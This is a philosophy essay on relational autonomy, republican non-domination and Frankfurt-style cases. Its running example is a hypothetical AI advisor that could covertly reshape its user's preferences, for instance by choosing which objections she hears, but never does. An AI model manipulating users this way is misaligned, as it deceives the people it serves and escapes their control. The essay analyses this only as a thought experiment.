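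### Objections to requiring social conditions

Oshana's account and Stoljar's later one hold that a person is autonomous only if she lives under certain social conditions. Westlund's account does not require this, because the critics a person answers to can be imaginary. Khader therefore excludes Westlund's account from her attack on theories that require such conditions. Stoljar's entry sets out several objections to those theories.

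John Christman charges Oshana with perfectionism. A political theory is perfectionist if it allows the state to favour some ideals of life over others because they are better. Christman thinks that Oshana builds an egalitarian ideal into the definition of autonomy, so that nobody could be autonomous under a non-egalitarian social arrangement, even one they endorsed after careful thought.

Stoljar replies that he has treated two claims as one. One can believe that equality is good whether or not people want it, and still deny that the state should promote it. Oshana could also be claiming only that if we want people to be autonomous, we need a fairly equal society. Humphries (2025) concedes in *Defending Relational Autonomy* that theories like Oshana's are perfectionist, but thinks their perfectionism is "thin" and need not worry anyone.

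Stoljar also turns the charge against Christman. His own safeguard about upbringing requires that a person have at least a minimal education. For most girls this means that schools must treat them equally, which some citizens reject. Christman therefore can't criticise Oshana from a neutral position. He can still say that his view requires less, because educating every girl is much easier than freeing every adult from other people's uncontrolled power.

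Autonomy normally protects a person from paternalism. Jules Holroyd, also writing in 2009, argues that a theory can't use autonomy to decide who gets this protection if it makes social relations a necessary condition of autonomy. Taliban Woman may think as clearly as anyone, yet she would lose her protection because of how her relatives treat her. Officials who took control of her life could say that she had no autonomy for them to violate. Oshana sometimes accepts a version of this result. Khader quotes her as saying that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a competent person's autonomy.

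Daventry answers by distinguishing the authority to govern oneself from actually doing so. A mayor still has the authority to govern a town when soldiers keep him out of the town hall. Similarly, Taliban Woman keeps her right to decide how to live, although her relatives prevent her from exercising it. Following Suzy Killmister, Daventry suggests that the capacity for self-government may be enough for this right. Jonathan Parry offers another basis in a paper that LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises. He argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. On this view, a competent woman would have that right under any government.

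Khader finds it ad hoc to divide autonomy in this way. If opportunities do not affect who is protected from coercion, she sees little point in calling them part of autonomy rather than just opportunities. But Oshana is concerned with more than opportunities. A serf whose lord lets him travel and choose his trade has many of them, but the lord can take any of them away whenever he likes. We need some way to describe what the serf lacks, even if "autonomy" turns out to be the wrong word.

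Humphries answers the charge of paternalism differently, arguing that paternalism needs power relations that, according to relational theories, undermine autonomy. An official who could overrule Taliban Woman at will would be one more person with power over her, so Oshana could hardly say that the official made her autonomous. This argument works well against open-ended powers, but less well against a narrow law that the woman could contest in court.

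Khader's main objection is that such theories can reinforce the oppression they condemn. In her example, Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, straightens her hair, watches her weight and takes care to seem agreeable, because clients and colleagues then think her more competent and less hostile. Stopping would harm her career, but continuing helps to maintain the expectation that women like her should do these things.

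Suppose Lydia now takes autonomy as an ideal to live up to. If autonomy means using the opportunities that bring success in her society, she should go on straightening her hair. If it means living as an equal, she should act as if nobody would punish her for stopping, and she will then bear the consequences. Neither is good advice. Oshana can reply that her theory describes a person's situation and does not recommend a way of behaving, as her verdict on the freed prisoner shows. Likewise, a definition of poverty does not imply that poor people should spend as though they were rich. Khader anticipates this reply and says that a theory with no advice for the oppressed cannot serve as a feminist ideal of character. That is true, but Oshana can leave that role to another ideal.

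Khader is more convincing about reformers. Stoljar can say that women need only the opportunity to break oppressive norms, and that nobody should force them to take it. But some opportunities depend on what everyone else does. Clare Chambers has argued for banning breast implants because a ban may be the best way to free women from the expectation of having large breasts. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy straightening her hair, and a similar rule stops her. If opportunities and self-direction are parts of a single good, a reformer can tell her that her new opportunities outweigh her loss, so her autonomy has increased. To avoid this, a theorist has to count opportunities and self-direction separately and say when, if ever, one may be traded for the other.

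The last objection is that it is disrespectful to tell a thoughtful woman that she is not autonomous. Westlund raises it against Oshana, and Friedman argues more generally that demanding theories encourage people to see others as failures. Daventry asks who is being disrespected. The critics seem to have in mind oppressed women who regard themselves as self-directing and have real powers of reflection. They cannot simply mean everyone who is autonomous, because the dispute is about who that is. But when a moral theory implies that someone who believes she acts well does not, people usually ask whether the theory is true, not whether it is disrespectful.

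Daventry also doesn't think that a woman's moral standing is at stake, since even the critics generally base that standing on her capacity for autonomy, and oppression need not remove that capacity. Diana Meyers worries that demanding theories of autonomy leave the victims of oppression with the work of becoming autonomous. Daventry replies that those who cause oppression or benefit from it have at least as strong a duty to end it. Humphries similarly sees a problem with the world rather than with the theory if many of us turn out to lack autonomy.

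These replies work better for Oshana than for Stoljar. Oshana can tell Taliban Woman that her mind is sound and that her relatives have too much power. Stoljar has to tell Jane that something is wrong with how she formed her desires, which Jane may reasonably find harder to accept, even if it is true.

### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Catriona Mackenzie has tried to reconcile the opposing sides by dividing autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination is having the opportunities to make and carry out important decisions about one's life. Self-governance is having the skills and capacities to do so. Self-authorization is seeing oneself as having the authority to decide and speak for oneself, and Mackenzie thinks people can sustain this attitude only if others recognise that authority.

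Each of the rival theories then describes a different dimension. Oshana is mainly concerned with self-determination, procedural theorists with self-governance and Westlund with self-authorization. The second devout woman has the skills of self-governance and authorizes herself when she answers her cousin, but has little self-determination. The scheme also helps with the people Meyers calls "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters", who flourish by defying an oppressive society. Meyers cites them against the view that oppression always damages autonomy. Mackenzie can agree with Meyers that they show a great deal of self-authorization, and with Oshana that the authorities control what they can do.

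This clarifies what the disputes are about but does not settle them. Stoljar asks in her entry whether each dimension is necessary for autonomy and whether any one is sufficient. Khader develops the problem through cases in which a reform would increase a woman's opportunities against her will. If self-governance always takes priority, it starts to look like the core of autonomy, with the other dimensions as useful additions. If it does not, Mackenzie needs to say how much self-governance a person may lose in exchange for better opportunities.

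The user of the AI advisor has the skills of self-governance, and she authorizes herself when she makes up her own mind about the job. She also had a real opportunity to take it. If self-determination requires only such opportunities, she does well in all three dimensions, and the advisor's unused power does not affect her autonomy. If it also requires protection from other people's power, as Oshana would require, she is not fully self-determining, because she has no check on the advisor.

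### When the advisor supplies the answers

Suppose a friend asks the user why she turned the job down, and she says she wants to live near her sister. This is her own answer, and she would pass Westlund's test if she were also ready to consider the friend's objections. But she might instead have asked the advisor to help her explain the decision, and then repeated its three arguments about family, money and burnout.

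Getting an argument from someone else does not disqualify it. The students in Cairo learned theirs from teachers and books, much as most people pick up their political arguments. On Westlund's account, the test is how the user responds to the next question. Suppose the friend points out that the sister is planning to emigrate. A user who has made the argument about family her own will see that this bears on her decision, and may ring the employer to ask if the job is still open. Another user might type the objection into her phone and read out the advisor's reply. She would be no more answerable than the wife who refers every question to her husband.

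But it would be harder to tell whether someone who relies on an AI advisor holds herself answerable for her decision. We can recognize Westlund's unresponsive Anti-Feminist by her stock replies. An advisor can supply a fresh, relevant reply to every objection, so the user's friends may believe she has thought deeply about the matter. Lee's warning about articulate people applies even more strongly here, because the fluency may be the advisor's. A better test would be to ask what she would do if the advisor's arguments turned out to be bad. If she would just ask for new ones, she is not holding herself answerable for the decision.

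The advisor could also act as the critic. Christman suggested in the 2011 symposium that if answerability is meant to ensure that we have good reasons for our values, we could answer to a machine, provided it was "cleverly programmed to ask the right questions". A user who asked her advisor to argue against her plans might well face tougher questions from it than from her friends. Christman meant the machine example as a difficulty for Westlund, since it suggests that relations with other people are not essential to autonomy.

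Westlund replies that answerability means recognising a demand that one party can legitimately make of another, not just sorting through reasons. It is unclear whether a machine can make such a demand, because on Westlund's account the user should be able to see why her reasons matter to the critic. But Westlund also allows imaginary critics, so the advisor could at least put to the user the objections that her sister or friends would raise.

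An advisor in this position would have some control over which objections the user heard. If it left out the one that would have changed her mind, she could sincerely answer all the others and still pass Westlund's test, like the woman in a closed community whom nobody has challenged. By stipulation her advisor has not done this, but her answerability would not protect her if it did, because she cannot respond to criticism that never reaches her.

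Even a user who only repeats the advisor's arguments may have a wish that is her own. Christman observes that a person who lacks the disposition to answer for her values may acquire it, go through all the questioning, and end up with the same values, which were hers all along. Westlund came to agree that autonomy and authenticity can occur separately, and that her test is better understood as a test of autonomy. The user may have loved her sister since childhood but be bad at explaining herself, in which case the wish is hers and only the defence comes from the advisor. If an advisor had steered her into wanting to stay, she might still sincerely hold herself answerable for that wish and defend it well. Westlund would then count her as self-governing, but whether the wish was her own would remain an open question.

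## The slave with a kind master and freedom as non-domination

Westlund asks how a person answers her critics, whereas republican political philosophers ask what other people could do to her. Their standard example is a Roman slave with a kind master. The slave comes and goes as he likes and picks his own friends. His master has never struck him or forbidden him anything, and has no wish to. Republicans hold that the slave is still unfree, because his master could interfere at any moment and nobody could prevent it.

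The name "republican" refers to the Roman republic, not to any modern party. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived this idea of freedom in the late twentieth century. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that the Romans used *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on his *dominus*, or master, however much latitude the master allowed. Its opposite was the position of the *liber*, or free citizen, who could make a standard range of choices under the law's protection, whatever others wanted him to do.

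### Why non-interference is not enough

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) reaches his own view through two simpler ones. Thomas Hobbes thought that a choice is unfree only if something prevents the person from doing what he wants. Isaiah Berlin saw that, on this view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin concluded that a choice is free only if every option is open, including those the person doesn't want.

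Pettit agrees, but adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors whenever he likes. Anyone who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper lets him. If open doors were enough for freedom, a person could also make himself free by flattering the doorkeeper. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, quotes Pettit's reply that nobody becomes free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". A slave who charms a cruel master into kindness has a much better life but is still under that master's power.

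This is a good argument against anyone who accepts Berlin's point about the prisoner, because both the prisoner and the flatterer adapt to someone else's power without changing it. However, it works best for slaves who need to flatter, and is harder to apply when the master would be kind even to a rude slave.

### Pettit's definition

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defined domination in three parts. One agent dominates another to the extent that

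1. it has the capacity to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so on an arbitrary basis, and
3. the interference would affect certain choices that are open to the other.

The first part requires only the capacity to interfere, which the master has even while he is asleep. Pettit now counts three things as interference: removing an option, replacing it with a different one, and misrepresenting it. The master could lock the gate, threaten to whip anyone who visits the tavern, or falsely tell the slave that the tavern has closed. Domination requires a will, so a flood that keeps the slave at home does not dominate him. Companies and states can dominate people because they make decisions and act on them.

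The master must know that he has this power, since a man who does not know he owns a slave cannot give the slave orders. Pettit's early work is less clear about whether the slave must know it too. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, reads the 1997 book as requiring the power to be common knowledge between the two. Pettit now says that a person may be dominated without being aware of it, and may realise only later that she was unfree. The user of the AI advisor could be in this position, since nothing she sees would show what the advisor can do.

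The second part, arbitrariness, has changed most. In 1997 Pettit held that interference is arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests and ideas of the person who suffers it. A kind master tracks his slave's interests, but nothing forces him to, so his interference is still arbitrary. If the tracking didn't have to be forced, a benevolent dictator's subjects would count as free.

By 2012 Pettit preferred to speak of "uncontrolled" rather than "arbitrary" power. McBride explains that "arbitrary" suggests a whim, whereas a government might persecute a minority under strict and predictable rules. Under the new wording, the minority is unfree because it has no control over the government. Frank Lovett, another republican, used to think that public and reliably enforced rules were enough to prevent domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*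 (2018), he accepted that even apartheid might have ceased to be domination if officials had kept strictly to its rules, though it would still have been oppressive. Publishing an AI advisor's rules and keeping to them would satisfy the early Lovett, but not Pettit if the users had no say in the rules.

Simpson retells an example of Pettit's that shows what control means. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and tells her to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him on his own terms, so she does not dominate him. She dominates him if she keeps the key because he has annoyed her, or even if she keeps it with good intentions because she has decided that he is better off sober.

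Under the third part, a person can be dominated in only one area of life. An employer may be able to sack a worker for her political opinions but have no say in where she lives. Pettit is mainly concerned with what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as speaking one's mind, choosing one's company, moving house or changing jobs. A stranger who could take the last seat in a café before you does little to threaten these liberties.

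### The eyeball test and contestation

No legal system can protect people completely, so Pettit needs to say how much protection is enough. He proposes the eyeball test, which says that people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from anyone's power to interfere with them. He uses it to settle both which choices need protection and how secure they must be. The test permits other kinds of inequality, so two citizens may be equally free to travel even if only one has a chauffeur.

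The test depends on whether people have reason to be afraid, not on whether they feel afraid. A timid citizen with secure rights passes it even if he trembles before officials, while a defiant slave fails it. The user does not fear her advisor, but she would have good reason to be wary if she knew that it could change what she wants from her career. The test still fits her less well than it fits the worker with the intolerant employer, because the worker knows whom to placate and what to keep quiet about, while the user has no idea what deference would gain her.

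Laws protect citizens from one another, but they also give the state power over everyone. Pettit thinks the state need not dominate its citizens if they share control of it on equal terms. Elections give them part of this control. The rest comes from contestation, the ability of any person or group to challenge a decision in the courts, in the media or on the streets. A minority that always loses elections particularly needs this ability.

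He judges the whole system by a "tough-luck test". Suppose the government builds a prison next to your home. The system passes if you have good reason to think this was bad luck, because it would have produced the same decision even if no official had anything against you. You may still campaign against the prison, and some official may be glad to see you suffer, as long as his ill will was not needed for the result.

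The slave can complain to his kind master, who may well give way. But if the master refuses, the slave has no one else to appeal to. The user of an AI advisor that politely considers every complaint has no more recourse than the slave, unless someone can make the advisor change.

The master also cannot free the slave by resolving never to interfere. According to Simpson, Pettit argued in 2012 that a man who thinks interference is wrong may still come to prefer it, through weakness or malice. Only an external check, such as a law that penalises interference or makes it unthinkable, can free the slave. Robert Sparrow has since applied this reasoning to a friendly superintelligence.

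### Garnett's pure social view

Pettit offers non-domination as a theory of freedom, and Garnett uses a similar idea to explain autonomy. His "pure social view" replaces Oshana's list with a single social condition: a person is autonomous to the extent that she can resist subjection to other people's wills.

Garnett defines subjection in steps. One person gets another to do something if he acts in order to bring it about and succeeds. Much of this influence is harmless, as when someone persuades a friend to come to dinner, so Garnett gives two conditions, either of which can make an influence harmless.

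- Reasonable resistance: she could reasonably have refused, given what she thought would happen if she did. A colleague who threatens to sulk does not subject her to his will, but an employer who threatens her livelihood may.
- Conformity of wills: she would endorse his intention if she knew what he was trying to get her to do and how. Her endorsement must not itself result from earlier subjection to someone's will.

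The first condition applies when someone changes a person's options, usually by a threat or an offer she cannot do without. The second matters most when someone changes her preferences. Garnett imagines hiring a hypnotist to help him stop smoking. She does not subject him to her will by removing his craving, but she does if she also plants a desire to buy her book. If a mother does not want anyone to convince her that her missing child is probably dead, a man who does so anyway imposes his will on her, even if he uses only honest argument.

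A woman may arrange her whole day around her husband's violent temper although he hardly thinks about her and isn't trying to make her do anything. Garnett says that she is subject to his will even though he does not subject her to it. When her options are at stake, she is subject to his will if she has no reasonable choice but to do what he wants.

Autonomy then depends on how easily others could subject a person to their will. A gullible man lacks autonomy even if he is lucky enough never to meet a swindler. In Garnett's example, a kind master has inherited a slave he has no interest in owning. He feels under pressure not to free the slave, but largely leaves him alone. The slave still lacks autonomy because, if the master changed his mind, the law would support him.

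According to Garnett, republicans have mostly worried about coercion and looked to institutions for protection. He extends their idea to psychological manipulation, and so to a person's own psychological defences. One defence is confidence in her own judgment. A woman who thinks she is less competent than other people will drop a well-supported belief merely because someone disagrees, which makes her easy to influence. Another defence is critical reflection. Garnett compares a school that trains its pupils to question what they learn with one that drills them never to do so. The first school's teachers have less control over their pupils' later lives because they cannot predict what the pupils will make of their lessons.

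The gap between the two philosophers is smaller than this suggests, since Pettit's list of interference now includes deceiving people and manipulating how they understand their options. But the hypnotist need not misrepresent anything to plant the desire. Garnett's conformity condition covers that case directly. It also covers an AI advisor that tells its user only the truth but chooses which truths to mention and when. It is debatable whether such an advisor misrepresents the user's options, but on Garnett's view the question is whether she would endorse what it was doing if she knew.

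Garnett's account leaves it less certain how autonomous the user is today. He treats autonomy as having enough resistance, and no single defence is essential. The user has legal rights, confidence and the habit of reflection, so most people would find her hard to push around. He also allows that a strong-minded person caught out on an isolated occasion may be highly autonomous. But the advisor's power over the user is lasting and extends to her work and her love life. Garnett sets aside any defence that would help only against "super-powered manipulators", because as far as we know we don't meet them. The user consults something close to one most days, so he has reason to say that she is less autonomous than she would be without the advisor.

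Garnett's account doesn't apply to her decision to turn down the job. He says that it covers only global autonomy and is not designed to show whether a patient's decision or a signature on a contract is autonomous. It can even apply to animals. Garnett is willing to say that cats are more autonomous than dogs, which makes sense if autonomy is about how hard they are to control, but would be odd if it were about whether they endorse their desires.

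### Whether everyone could dominate everyone

If having a power over someone is enough for domination, even when nobody uses it, then almost everyone seems to be dominated, because a few neighbours acting together could overpower almost anyone. Simpson develops this objection with the example of a slave who has three masters. Any two of them can overpower him, but none can do it alone. In the first version, one master wants to attack and the other two refuse to help. The slave is safe only while both keep refusing, so each of those two clearly seems to dominate him. In the second version, all three masters are kind. The slave still has reason to stay on good terms with them, and only their kindness protects him. If one master's kindness is not enough to make a slave free, it is hard to see why the kindness of three would be.

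The same reasoning applies outside slavery. Simpson imagines a Dalit, a member of a caste once called "untouchable", drawing water from a village well that upper castes also use. Villagers have killed Dalits for this within living memory. Suppose everyone in the village now rejects the caste system. Only this change of heart protects him, and Pettit does not count it as a check.

Pettit cannot simply deny that unorganised people have power together, because he relies on the power of citizens to resist a bad government, and no citizen can carry out a revolution alone. Simpson argues that if such a loose group has the power to restrain a state, it also has the power to attack any one of its members. He concludes that either the state dominates each citizen or the other citizens do, so republican freedom is impossible. Niko Kolodny drew a similar conclusion in a 2023 book.

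Pettit replies by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, or merely possible *that* such an agent will come to exist. Only the first is domination, while the second is a risk that deserves worry in proportion to its probability. A crowd does dominate you if its members already know they would back one another. In Pettit's example, you walk into a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows the others would support him if he told you to leave.

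Lovett calls such a crowd a latent team. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a homeless man who enters an upscale restaurant to use the toilet. Any diner who objects can expect the staff and the other diners to join in. A class of students could drive out their professor if they all tried, but normally no student can expect the rest to follow, so they do not dominate her.

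To explain how citizens can restrain a state without becoming a new master, Pettit compares a town council with the lifeguards it employs. The council can work out a plan for almost any problem, whereas the lifeguards have a few set plans for particular emergencies. Citizens are like the lifeguards because they have established ways of voting, suing and protesting, but no joint plan for persecuting one of their number. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road, but this gives them no collective power to attack cyclists. Kolodny objects that citizens could stop restraining the state and let it persecute the person. Pettit answers that citizens can share a plan for restraining the state without sharing a plan to stop restraining it.

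This is a good reply to the claim that everyone is always dominated, but it helps less with the village well. The villagers are no longer a latent team because each rejects caste and knows that the others do. Anyone tempted to attack would find himself alone or opposed. The external check on each villager is therefore his neighbours' convictions, so Simpson seems right that freedom has to rest partly on other people's good character, which older republicans called civic virtue.

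Simpson concludes that people with sufficient inner restraint do not threaten anyone's freedom. By that reasoning, the slave of a sufficiently virtuous master would be free. The village example does not support a conclusion that strong, because the villagers restrain one another, while nobody restrains the master. An AI advisor that can act alone is in the master's position, so its user can accept Simpson's point about crowds and still object to the advisor.

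### Whether a harmless power matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that people have reason to care only about how likely interference is. In Simpson's summary of their argument, a liberal view that accounts for the probability of interference over time already includes everything worth having in republican freedom. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could crush anybody but lives as a recluse. Kramer thinks the giant's power does not make his neighbours any less free.

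Pettit's point about flattery does not settle the dispute. Carter and Kramer can also say that a slave who has to flatter his master is less free, because he cannot go to the tavern without flattering his master first. They and Pettit disagree about a slave whose master needs no flattery and will almost certainly never interfere.

Pettit answers that there are two separate grounds for concern. One is the chance that someone will interfere, which is why a cruel master is worse than a kind one. The other is being in someone's power, which remains a concern however small that chance becomes. Suppose two tenants are equally unlikely to lose their homes this year. One could lose hers only to a landslide, and the other only if her landlord decided on a whim to evict her. The second tenant has a complaint that the first lacks, because she keeps her home only with her landlord's permission.

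That shows that people care about more than probability, but not that the second tenant is less free. Simpson fears that the two sides will go on disagreeing about the word. Some feminist philosophers also find Pettit too suspicious of care. A devoted nurse has the power to throw a patient down the stairs, but Marilyn Friedman suggests that only actual or attempted interference should count as domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Victoria Costa replies that a wife who avoids her husband's violence by placating him would then not count as dominated. Republicans can also reply that a nurse whom the law would punish has much less power than one who answers to nobody.

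### Whether the real complaint is inferiority

Kolodny agrees that something is wrong with the slave's position even when the master is kind, but he thinks republicans have misdescribed it, and that the slave's complaint is that he ranks below another person. As Pettit presents the theory, a person may be subordinate because someone else has power over him, has more power than he does over third parties, or receives more regard without good reason. This subordination exists only if the people involved register it, which happens when the superior uses or welcomes his advantage in a way the inferior notices, or when the inferior shows fear of it or gratitude for the superior's restraint. It is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if it is brief, limited or easy to escape. Kolodny also thinks that only a human being can be someone's superior, since ranking a person below an organisation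 is a category mistake.

In his reply, Pettit first disputes Kolodny's claim that "mastery" and "servitude" refer to subordination and not just to exposure to another's will. Pettit thinks that a master is first of all someone with power, and that he gains high rank once people know about it. He accepts that slavery can motivate either Kolodny's theory or the republican one, since it is wrong for several reasons at once. The example therefore cannot show that Kolodny has identified the true complaint and republicans only an approximation of it.

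Kolodny also calls republicans "possibilists", because they seem to object to what happens in an imaginary world where the master turns cruel. Pettit draws the same distinction between two kinds of possibility in reply, arguing that the master's power is a fact about this world and the imaginary one only helps to describe it. Kolodny grants that power over someone depends on what you can do to her as well as on what you do.

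Pettit's most telling argument is that if subordination depends on attitudes, people can end it by changing their attitudes. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, her subordination would end if Torvald had nothing but goodwill towards her and perhaps regretted his legal power. Nora could also end it herself by refusing to submit, and so might be partly to blame if she didn't. Republicans hold that Torvald's goodwill leaves her as dependent as before, and that only a change in the law or something equally effective would help. Such a law would protect her even if she never heard of it, just as antibodies protect people who don't know they have them.

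The same difference affects how the two sides judge governments. Kolodny thinks officials will not subordinate citizens if they act for impersonal reasons, live under their own laws, answer to the public and allow everyone equal influence. Pettit points out that officials could respect these standards by choice or because citizens make them do so. Respecting them by choice might be enough to end subordination, but ending domination requires citizens to enforce them.

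Kolodny has some room to reply, because he distinguishes mere power from authority that people's habits have made routine, a distinction Pettit leaves out for simplicity. A husband's authority over his wife might be a public rank that he keeps even if he privately regrets it. In that case, Torvald's goodwill would not remove Nora's inferiority either.

Hidden power is a harder problem for Kolodny. The user of the AI advisor feels neither fear nor gratitude, because she does not know what it could do. On Kolodny's view, she also cannot be its inferior, because it is not a human being. She might have a complaint against the people who run the advisor, but only once their power over her became apparent. Anyone who thinks something is already wrong with her position has a reason to prefer Pettit's account.

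### From freedom to autonomy

Pettit describes his subject as social freedom, which he separates from free will and from the freedom that weakness of will reduces. He does not claim that an undominated person is autonomous. In a passage of his 1997 book that McBride quotes, he says that people can have non-domination without self-mastery, but can hardly have meaningful self-mastery without non-domination. An addict with secure rights and fair employers, for example, has non-domination but lacks self-mastery.

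Non-domination is therefore not enough for autonomy if autonomy requires self-mastery. A theory of autonomy would also need to include conditions on the person, such as the abilities and self-respect on Oshana's list. Garnett avoids adding these as separate requirements by defining self-rule as the absence of rule by others. His definition explains why reflection usually helps, since it makes people harder to control, but it also implies that an addict whom nobody can exploit is fully autonomous.

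For the slave, the more important question is whether non-domination is necessary for autonomy. Pettit's remark about self-mastery could be a causal claim that people in someone else's power seldom develop or keep the habit of directing themselves. If so, a slave who has kept that habit would be autonomous though unfree. Anyone who denies this must also claim that self-government partly means being independent of other people's wills. Oshana and Garnett both claim this, but the example of the kind master does not prove it. If a small country passes its own laws for a century beside a neighbour that could easily have annexed it, some people will say that it governed itself throughout, and others that it did so only with the neighbour's permission.

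Even with that addition, the theory concerns the slave's position, not his desires. Pettit applies it to single choices as well as to persons, so he would call the slave's choice to spend an evening in the tavern unfree. But he would call it unfree because the master could have prevented it, regardless of how the slave came to like the tavern.

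## A manipulator who could act but never does

A master can keep his slave out of the tavern, but he can't easily make the slave dislike it. An AI advisor that knows its user well could change what she wants, so its power bears more directly on whether her preferences are her own. Harry Frankfurt, whose theory ranks desires in levels, also devised a case that helps isolate this question, in which a manipulator is ready to act but never needs to.

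### Black and Jones

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacks the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an act he was unable to avoid. In his example, a man called Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and somebody then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible. But Jones might take the threat seriously enough that he would have given in to it, and still act only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks that in this case Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, because the threat did not lead him to act.

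A critic could say that the calmer Jones was still able to defy the threat and suffer the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his intentions. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones were going to decide against the action, Black would make him decide for it, perhaps with a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Frankfurt suggests that Black could tell from Jones's face, which has always twitched before he chose one of the options and never before he chose the other. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

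Jones could not have done otherwise, yet it would be strange to excuse him, because "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence", in Frankfurt's words. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine programmed to do what Black does would work equally well, so the example does not depend on Black being a person.

Some philosophers reply that Jones did have an alternative, though a very small one. Black has to detect some early sign of Jones's decision, and Jones could have given a different one. The teaching notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call this the "flicker of freedom" response.

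The advisor's user had far more than a flicker of freedom. Black will intervene if Jones wavers, while the advisor could steer the user but has no plan to. If she had decided to take the job, nothing would have stopped her. Pettit would say that an agent actively controls another's choice if it hinders an option in advance, or would hinder the option if the person selected it. The agent has only "virtual or standby" control if it could hinder the option should it want to. On this definition, Black actively controls Jones even though he never intervenes, whereas the advisor has only standby control. If Black's readiness to intervene leaves Jones's decision his own, it is hard to see how the advisor's unused power could make the user's decision any less hers.

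But Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, and a person might be responsible for an act without governing himself, or the reverse. Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up admiring his father and sharing his desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolf thinks JoJo is not responsible for what he does, because his upbringing destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. The entry adds that JoJo's acts might still come from his own agency. If so, Frankfurt's verdict about Jones's responsibility does not by itself settle whether Jones is autonomous.

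Frankfurt's reasoning is more useful here than his conclusion. He asks us to take away the circumstance that made it impossible for Jones to do otherwise and see whether this changes what Jones did or why he did it. We can ask the same about the origin of a wish. Mackenzie and Stoljar suggested in 2000 that the debates on free will and relational autonomy have separate concerns. Holroyd (2011), in *The metaphysics of relational autonomy*, argued that these concerns overlap. She found, for example, that Stoljar's conditions for autonomous choice are in tension with incompatibilism, the view that nobody governs herself if earlier causes determine everything she does. A relational theorist who thinks that unused power matters to a choice likewise needs to answer Frankfurt's argument.

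### The argument in steps

Someone who thinks that the advisor's unused power makes the user's preferences inauthentic could argue as follows.

1. The advisor has uncontrolled power over the user's preferences.
2. Anyone subject to such a power is dominated.
3. A dominated person lacks global autonomy.
4. Only a person who has global autonomy has authentic preferences.
5. Therefore the user's preferences are not authentic.

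The conclusion follows from the steps before it. The first step is true by stipulation, and the second follows from Pettit's definition of domination if the advisor, or the company behind it, is an agent that knows what it can do. Oshana would accept the third, because she thinks autonomy requires immunity to arbitrary interference. Garnett would accept a weaker version, on which lasting power over central parts of someone's life reduces her autonomy but may not take it below the threshold.

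Only step 4 concerns where a preference came from or whose it is, and neither Oshana nor Garnett accepts that step. Oshana's theory is about a person's condition, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone living in slavery could lack global autonomy and still have local autonomy over particular preferences. Garnett gives the example of a Western woman who marries a Saudi man and moves to his country. He says her choice may be perfectly autonomous even though it leads to a less autonomous life, given the status of women there. He adds that this is why John Christman's objections, which work better against social theories of local autonomy, do not undermine his view.

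Garnett's example shows only that a person can autonomously enter such a life, because the woman chooses before anyone has power over her. Slavery is a better test of what happens afterwards. If step 4 were true, a slave's wish to be free would not be his own, because he lacks global autonomy. His master could then say that the slave himself did not object to being enslaved. But people who condemn slavery partly because slaves hate it need that hatred to be the slaves' own.

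A defender of the argument could retreat to the narrower claim that a preference is authentic only if nobody has uncontrolled power over that preference. A feudal lord controls his serf's work but may have no means of changing the serf's love for his village, whereas the advisor could change the user's wish to live near her sister. With this claim, the argument goes directly from its first step to its conclusion and no longer relies on domination or global autonomy.

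But masters have had some power over wishes too. Garnett observes that violence alone could not have sustained slavery, because constantly watching and punishing every slave would have cost too much. Slave societies also relied on ideologies that persuaded slaves they were unfit to be anything else. Suppose a master could have persuaded one slave of this but never did. The slave still longs for freedom, and it would be very odd to say that the longing isn't his because his master could have talked him out of it. The narrower claim therefore needs support beyond the mere existence of the power.

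### By the watcher's leave

Pettit's account of standby control may seem to apply to an advisor who could manipulate a user but never does. Pettit says that when someone else could interfere at will with a person's choice, she chooses as she wishes only because the other allows it. Philosophers also call this control by invigilation, after the supervisor who watches an exam and can step in at any moment. On this account, the user would want to live near her sister only because the advisor lets her go on wanting it.

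Here "because" can refer to a condition or to an explanation. The advisor's restraint is a condition of her keeping the wish, just as her continued good health is, but it does not explain why she wants to be near her sister rather than, say, near the sea. Suppose a journalist sends an article to an editor who is free to rewrite every sentence, and the editor prints it untouched. The journalist had no secure control over what would appear under her name, and she may reasonably want a better contract, but she wrote the words. If the editor had lacked that power and nothing else had changed, she would have written the same article for the same reasons.

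A watcher like Black has real control over what sort of decisions Jones will make, because he would have replaced any decision he disliked. But that control does not explain how Jones came to make this particular decision. Similarly, if a choir admits only people who can sing in tune, its auditions explain why no one in the choir sings flat. They do not explain why Anna, one of its members, can sing in tune, which she learned from her father.

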